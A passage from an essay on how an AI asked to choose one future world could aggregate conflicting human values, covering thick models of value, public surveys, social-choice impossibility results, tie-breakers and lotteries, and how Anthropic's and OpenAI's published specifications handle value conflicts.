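*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to institutions. A person who joins a social network may want meaningful connection. The recommendation software records engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each stage loses some information about what the person wanted. Preferences inferred from behaviour don't distinguish a value from an addiction, so endless scrolling looks like evidence that people want to scroll.

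Edelman and colleagues object to written constitutions too, because plain text doesn't specify what a value is or how one value supports another. A moderation system that follows a rule against slurs may ban the minorities who have reclaimed them. A slogan can get into a constitution as easily as a considered principle. The scary story fits this complaint, since the principle didn't indicate its purpose.

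As an alternative, Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record why people care about something and how it relates to their other commitments. Suppose two groups disagree about free speech. Their preferences show only that one group ranks it above moderating harmful content and the other ranks it below. A thick model would also record that the first group values free speech because it helps people find the truth, and that the second puts human dignity and safety first. The groups can then discuss those reasons and perhaps find a rule that serves both. Edelman and colleagues concede that such models are "still mostly theoretical".

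They compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say. In the same way, the model would limit what can count as a value but leave each community to decide which values to hold. This neutrality is difficult to maintain because the model has to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions. Chen, for example, wants permanent pleasure. If that counts as a value under the model, Bliss remains a candidate. If it counts as something like an addiction, Bliss is excluded before anyone votes, and the designers have rejected hedonism while claiming only to define a format.

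Standards for social roles face a similar difficulty. People often contest them, and Tan and colleagues themselves ask whose judgments should settle them. OpenAI's participants were all considering a single role, a general-purpose assistant, and still disagreed with its rules about erotica and political persuasion. The difficulty may be small for a narrower role, such as a chess tutor, but it is severe for an AI that chooses a universe, because that role has no established practice to take standards from. People would have to invent them, and Ada, Ben and Chen would each want standards that favoured their own world.

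Knowing people's reasons is more useful for finding a compromise than knowing only their rankings. If Ben wants Stars because he loves exploration, the AI might look for ways to let him explore without filling Ada's sky. But if he wants Stars because he thinks an unsettled galaxy is a terrible waste, and Ada thinks a settled one is a desecration, their reasons only show how deeply they disagree.

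### From chatbots to universes

These studies asked people how a chatbot should answer or what they thought about current issues, not which world they would choose. Chatbot rules are easier to agree on because a company can revise them within months and a user who dislikes one chatbot can try another. A chatbot can also stay neutral. The public's constitution favours balanced information and answers that acknowledge more than one correct view, so people with opposed views could both vote for it. An AI that has to build Garden, Stars or Bliss can't present all sides and leave the choice to the user.

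Anthropic (2026) comes somewhat closer by asking about broader hopes. It surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, followed by helping people with disabilities at 36%. The most common fear was job losses, at 64%. These answers suggest some first steps that many people would welcome. But Moorhouse and MacAskill's warning about shallow agreement applies here, since people who all want to cure cancer can still disagree about what people should do with the galaxies.

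The samples were also narrow, which matters more when defining a universe than when designing a chatbot. Huang et al. consulted only Americans who already knew about generative AI, OpenAI consulted only people who could read English, and Tessler et al. consulted only people in the United Kingdom. A broader survey could represent everyone alive today, but not the people who would exist only in Stars.

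The public's constitution includes a principle that the model should choose the answer "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" and another that it should respect human autonomy. An AI that followed the first principle literally could not impose any of the three worlds, even if it had correctly calculated that most people would prefer that world. The voters had a chatbot in mind, though, and might make exceptions for a system that could end disease.

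## How an arbiter can break a tie

Suppose people do authorise an AI to choose one world for everyone, and it adds up Borda points from their orderings. Garden, Stars and Bliss get 6 points each. A better voting rule would not break the tie, because nothing in the three orderings favours one world over another.

### Why fair rules cannot always name a winner

Four conditions seem reasonable for a rule that picks a world from people's orderings. It should treat people alike, so that the result doesn't depend on who holds which ordering. It should treat worlds alike, so that if everyone swaps two worlds in their ordering, the result swaps them too. It should respect unanimity, as the Pareto condition requires. And it should always pick exactly one world.

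No rule can do all this for Ada, Ben and Chen. Suppose a rule picks Garden, and we then replace Garden with Stars, Stars with Bliss, and Bliss with Garden in each ordering.

| Person | Ordering before | Ordering after |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | Garden, Stars, Bliss | Stars, Bliss, Garden |
| Ben | Stars, Bliss, Garden | Bliss, Garden, Stars |
| Chen | Bliss, Garden, Stars | Garden, Stars, Bliss |

Because the rule treats worlds alike, it must now pick Stars. But both columns contain the same three orderings, just held by different people, and because the rule treats people alike, it must still pick Garden. It can't pick both, and a rule that picked Stars or Bliss at the start would run into the same contradiction.

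The proof has not used unanimity so far, but it needs that condition if the list also includes Agony, which everyone ranks last. The replacements don't move Agony, so a rule that always picks Agony would avoid the contradiction, and only unanimity excludes such a rule.

*Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2015) gives a general result that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1983. When nobody's ordering contains ties, a rule that meets all four conditions exists if and only if the number of people is not divisible by any whole number from 2 up to the number of worlds.

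| People | Worlds | Divisor in the range | Does such a rule exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 5 | 3 | None | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | No |
| 25 | 4 | None | Yes |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | No |

An even number of people always fails, because 2 divides it. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives the simplest case, in which two people disagree about two options. An odd number also fails once there are at least as many worlds as people, because every number divides itself. An AI that can arrange a whole universe could offer far more than eight billion worlds, so no human population would pass.

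*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) proves that without unanimity, a rule can meet the other three conditions unless the number of worlds is a sum of divisors of the number of people, leaving out the divisor 1. With three people and four worlds, a rule can meet all three, because the only divisor left is 3 and no sum of threes makes 4. But if the fourth world is Agony, the rule can meet them only by picking Agony.

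The theorem shows that every such rule fails for some combination of orderings, but in a large population those combinations are rare. If eight billion people each chose between two worlds by tossing a coin, the chance of an exact tie would be about 1 in 112,000, and it would be much smaller if people even slightly favored one world.

It also covers only rules that use orderings alone. In the three-person example, Ada gives her second choice 6, Ben gives his 3 and Chen gives his 8. These utilities are not symmetrical, so adding them up produced a winner, Garden. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, shows that the same reasoning applies to chess tournaments, sports leagues and anything else with contestants to rank. A tie-breaker can use any other information, such as the record of past games. But if exchanging two contestants leaves all that information unchanged, no even-handed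 rule can separate them. Feys proves that a reasonable strict tie-breaker therefore has two parts. One separates the contestants as far as the information allows, and the other adds something arbitrary, such as a coin toss or alphabetical order.

One of Feys's examples is the 2010 Wimbledon tennis match in which John Isner beat Nicolas Mahut 70–68 in the final set. Wimbledon later introduced a short playoff at 12–12 in the final set. Feys thinks this only moves the arbitrariness elsewhere, because nothing in the match up to that point determines who will win the playoff. That seems too harsh, because a playoff still tests the players' skill at tennis, unlike a coin toss. An AI facing a tie could similarly ask Ada, Ben and Chen how strongly they feel, or why they want what they want, before choosing at random. It would still need a common scale to compare their answers.

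### Ties, incomparable worlds and uncertainty

The AI should also check whether the worlds are actually tied. Suppose it thinks one of Garden and Stars is worth 18 in total and the other 10, with equal chances of either being the better one. Each world then has an expected value of 14. If the AI found out which was better, it could build the one worth 18, gaining 4 on average. It should keep investigating unless doing so would lose more than 4 in value.

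If both worlds are worth exactly 14, there is no better one to find, so the AI loses nothing by the rule's standard if it tosses a coin.

When two worlds are incomparable, as Garden and Stars are to Dana, more facts may not help her choose. The AI can keep a record of its choices to avoid leading her from Garden-plus to Stars and then to plain Garden. Once it has given up Garden-plus, it should rule out plain Garden. It also has a good reason to let Dana choose for herself, since her choice can commit her to one of the two worlds even though no argument could.

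An AI may be unable to tell which of the three situations it is in. Under coherent extrapolated volition, it would then leave the matter alone rather than guess.

### What each tie-breaker favours

If the tie is real and the AI must still act, it needs a tie-breaker, and nearly all of them favour somebody.

| Tie-breaker | Who or what gains |
|---|---|
| Keep the present world | People who are comfortable in it |
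| Follow a fixed order of worlds | Whichever world the designers listed first |
| Let a chosen person decide | That person |
| Follow a random person's ordering | Nobody in advance, but popular second choices lose |
| Give every tied world an equal chance | Worlds with few supporters |
| Wait | The present world, and groups that are growing |
| Let the AI judge | The values its makers trained into it |

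Designers give up treating worlds alike if they break ties with a fixed order of worlds, or treating people alike if they let a chosen person decide. Bubboloni and Gori show that they can give up less. If only Ada has a special role, as chair, a rule can break every tie while treating Ben and Chen alike and favouring no world. This works for any number of people. Alternatively, the designers could single out one world, perhaps Garden because it most resembles the present. With three people and three worlds, a rule can then break every tie while still treating Stars and Bliss alike. With an even number of people it can't, because they could split equally between Stars and Bliss.

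Neither method is neutral in its effects. In the three-way tie, Garden wins if the chair picks her own favourite, and it also wins if it has priority. Garden is Ben's worst world, and he would have no reason to care which method produced it.

Waiting can break a tie by changing who votes. Suppose Ada has a daughter who grows up to share her ordering. Garden then has 9 points, Stars 8 and Bliss 7, and the AI builds Garden. If Ben had first raised a child who shared his ordering, the AI would have built Stars. Waiting also delays the benefits for everybody who would be better off in any of the three worlds, and some of them may die before the AI acts.

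### Random dictatorship and maximal lotteries

Under random dictatorship, the AI draws one person at random and follows that person's ordering. In the example, each of the three worlds gets a one-third chance. More generally, a world that 1% of people put first gets a 1% chance. The method treats all people equally and all worlds equally, and nobody gains by lying, because a person's stated ordering matters only if the AI draws that person, and the AI then follows it.

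Picking a dictator at random can miss a compromise that everyone would prefer to the draw. Suppose all three people rank a fourth world, Harbour, second and value it at 9. A random dictator would never choose it. Ada expects (10 + 6 + 0)/3 = 5.3 from the draw, Ben 4.3 and Chen 6, so all three would do better if Harbour were guaranteed.

Maximal lotteries avoid this. A maximal lottery assigns each world a probability so that, if the AI drew one world from it and another from any other lottery, on average at least as many people would prefer the first world as the second. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it. Harbour is the Condorcet winner here because it beats each of the other three worlds by 2 votes to 1, so the AI would build Harbour.

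Without Harbour, there is a majority cycle. Call the chances of the three worlds g, s and b. Compare the lottery with building Garden for certain. The lottery does better by one vote when it draws Bliss, because Bliss beats Garden by 2 to 1, and worse by one vote when it draws Stars. So b must be at least as large as s. The comparison with Stars requires g to be at least as large as b, and the comparison with Bliss requires s to be at least as large as g. Putting these together,

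g ≥ b ≥ s ≥ g,

so all three are equal, and each world gets one third. This is also the best strategy in rock, paper, scissors, and Nash learning uses the same idea to train language models.

When the majorities differ in size, the maximal lottery gives the worlds unequal chances. Suppose seven people prefer Garden to Stars by 5 to 2, Stars to Bliss by 5 to 2, and Bliss to Garden by 4 to 3. The lottery gives Garden and Bliss a 3/7 chance each and Stars a 1/7 chance. Bliss gets a high chance despite losing heavily to Stars because it is the only world that beats Garden.

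*Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) compares the methods by assuming that people judge a lottery by how often it gives them something better than the alternative would. On this measure, random dictatorship can miss an improvement that everyone would welcome, as it did with Harbour. Maximal lotteries don't, but they sometimes let people gain by lying. If Ada falsely puts Stars above Garden, Stars beats both other worlds and the AI builds it for certain. She values Stars at 6 and the lottery she would get by being honest at 5.3. The same lie would hurt her under random dictatorship, because she would get a two-thirds chance of Stars and a one-third chance of Bliss, a lottery she values at only 4.

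The case for maximal lotteries is stronger if the AI can read people's preferences directly. But both maximal lotteries and random dictatorship need a filter to exclude hellish worlds. Random dictatorship gives such a world a 1% chance if 1% of people rank it first, and a maximal lottery is certain to choose it if it beats each rival by even a single vote.

### Whether chance makes a choice fair

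The philosopher John Taurek defended tossing a coin even when one side has far more people. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagines that one person needs all of a drug to survive and five others need a fifth each. He would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance of living. He denied that five deaths are simply worse than one, because each person loses only their own life and nobody suffers the combined loss.

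Most philosophers reject this. T. M. Scanlon developed one objection in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). When there is one person on each side, a coin toss seems right. But if a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses the coin, that person's life has made no difference to what the rescuer does. A middle course is to use random dictatorship, drawing one of the six people at random and saving that person's side, which gives the five a five-sixths chance of rescue.

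John Broome's *Fairness* (1990) gives an account of why lotteries are fair. He distinguishes claims, which are reasons to give someone something because you owe it to them, from other reasons, such as the good it would do. Fairness requires meeting people's claims in proportion to their strength. If several people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, meeting only one claim is unfair. A lottery reduces the unfairness by giving each person an equal chance, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for the thing itself. He also thinks that other reasons can outweigh fairness, so a rescuer may save five people instead of one without holding a lottery if enough is at stake.

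Broome's account suits a choice of worlds better than Taurek's, because it doesn't require the AI to give one person's favourite the same chance as the favourite of eight billion. But Broome's account depends on what people have a claim to. Ada surely has a claim not to end up in Agony, but it is less obvious that anybody owes her Garden just because she wants it. She may have a claim to an equal say in what happens to everyone, which random dictatorship would respect. Even with an equal chance of deciding, people can expect to get different amounts of what they want. In the three-way draw, Ben expects 4.3 and Chen expects 6.

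Someone who accepts lotteries for scarce medicine may still balk at drawing lots for the universe. Repeated draws tend to even out. If Ada, Ben and Chen drew lots for 300 separate decisions, each would win about 100, with a roughly 95% chance of winning between 84 and 116. With only one draw, one of them wins everything and the other two get nothing. And if the rule that produced the tie was mistaken, nobody can go back and correct it.

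However, picking Garden without a draw would be just as permanent and would leave Ben no better off. The objection therefore counts more against irreversible choices than against chance. It supports drawing lots for something smaller, such as which world to try for the next hundred years. A hundred-year trial would work for Garden and probably for Stars, at least until the starships were too far away to recall. It might not work for Bliss, because nobody living there would ever want the trial to end. Dividing resources, where possible, also avoids the single draw.

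### How developers tell models to handle conflicting values

Letting an AI use its own judgment is the tie-breaker closest to current practice. Users constantly give language models requests that set one value against another, and developers publish documents on how the models should respond.

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which Anthropic uses in training its model Claude, sets out four priorities. Claude should be safe, meaning that it doesn't undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI. It should also be ethical, follow Anthropic's more specific guidelines and be helpful. When these conflict, the earlier ones should generally win, but the ranking is "holistic rather than strict", so Claude should weigh the lower priorities too and not use them only as tie-breakers. Under a strict ranking, helpfulness would count only when two answers were exactly equal in safety,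 ethics and compliance with the guidelines, which would rarely happen.

Seven absolute prohibitions are exempt from this weighing. Claude must never, for example, help anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties, help disempower most of humanity, or help a group seize illegitimate absolute control. Askell and Carlsmith treat these as filters that remove options before the weighing begins. They restrict only what Claude does, so Claude can always comply with all of them at once by refusing to act. A list of goals would not guarantee this, because goals can conflict.

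Within these limits, Askell and Carlsmith leave a great deal to judgment. They list, in no particular order, 14 values that may conflict, including privacy, political freedom, individual wellbeing and animal welfare. They also list considerations for judging possible harms, such as how likely, severe and reversible they are. In one example, an AI discovers halfway through a task what looks like a huge fraud by the business it is working for. They think it should usually raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own, because it may lack context and somebody may have planted the evidence to deceive it.

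In the complete edition of *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to give balanced information on contested political and social questions, present several perspectives where there is no moral or factual consensus, and share its opinions only when asked. Anthropic lets businesses that build products on Claude switch off this balance for some purposes, such as debate practice.

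Askell and Carlsmith also address what "ethical" means when people disagree. If there is a true ethics that binds every rational being, they hope Claude will follow it. If there isn't, they want Claude to follow whatever consensus would emerge as humanity's moral traditions developed in ways people endorsed. If there is neither, they want Claude to follow the ideals in their document, including honesty and care for everyone affected, as people committed to those ideals would refine them.

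The middle step resembles coherent extrapolated volition, and the last is a tie-breaker that favours the authors' own ideals. They acknowledge that it is not fully neutral. The tie-breaker applies when reflection has failed to bring people together, which is when Ada, Ben and Chen would need an arbiter. But an AI could be honest and care about everyone affected, and still not know whether to build Garden, Stars or Bliss.

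Askell and Carlsmith probably would not want the AI to build any of the proposed universes. They would rather start from a world with about as much diversity and balance of power as today's than take a more centralised path, even one based on values that appeal to them now. They also ask Claude to accept a worse expected outcome in return for less variance, especially in unfamiliar situations. That is a reason against choosing a universe by lottery, and against most other ways of settling its future all at once.

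Lawfare criticises the document for listing conflicting values and in effect telling Claude to "weigh these, good luck". It also says the values are those of Western liberals and centre on the autonomous individual. The first complaint is fair, though writing a fixed formula for weighing 14 values would mean settling in advance the disputes that people have failed to settle. The second is harder to answer. A community that puts family duty above personal choice would want a different list, and letting Claude use judgment to weigh the values doesn't help if the list omits what that community values most.

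OpenAI relies more on who is giving the instructions. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that runs from the company's own rules through developers to users. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. A model that worked this way would choose between Garden and Stars by looking for a legitimate instruction, not by calculating which was better. This limits the damage if the model's moral judgment is poor, but the same tie can arise among the people giving the instructions. Rank settles a disagreement between a developer and a user, but the chain of command cannot break a tie between Ada, Ben and Chen if they all have the same rank.

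For controversial subjects, OpenAI wants thoughtful answers that don't promote an agenda. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition, places the rule to take an objective point of view at the user level, which makes it a default that people can change.

Experiments suggest that written priorities do not fully determine what models choose. In *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) gave language models 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas, each a choice between two actions that served different values. Models from different companies favoured different values, and instructions to put one value first did not reliably change their choices. Those models are now far out of date, so current ones may follow such instructions better.

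A larger experiment, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), tested the written rules for models as well as the models themselves. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI requests in which a model could not fully satisfy two legitimate principles at once. The answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases, and in those cases the answer a user got depended on which company's model they asked. Wide disagreement often pointed to a fault in the written rules, such as two principles that contradicted each other or one that readers could interpret in several ways. Zhang and colleagues chose the requests to be difficult, so the number doesn't show how often models disagree in ordinary use, and Anthropic has since replaced its constitution.
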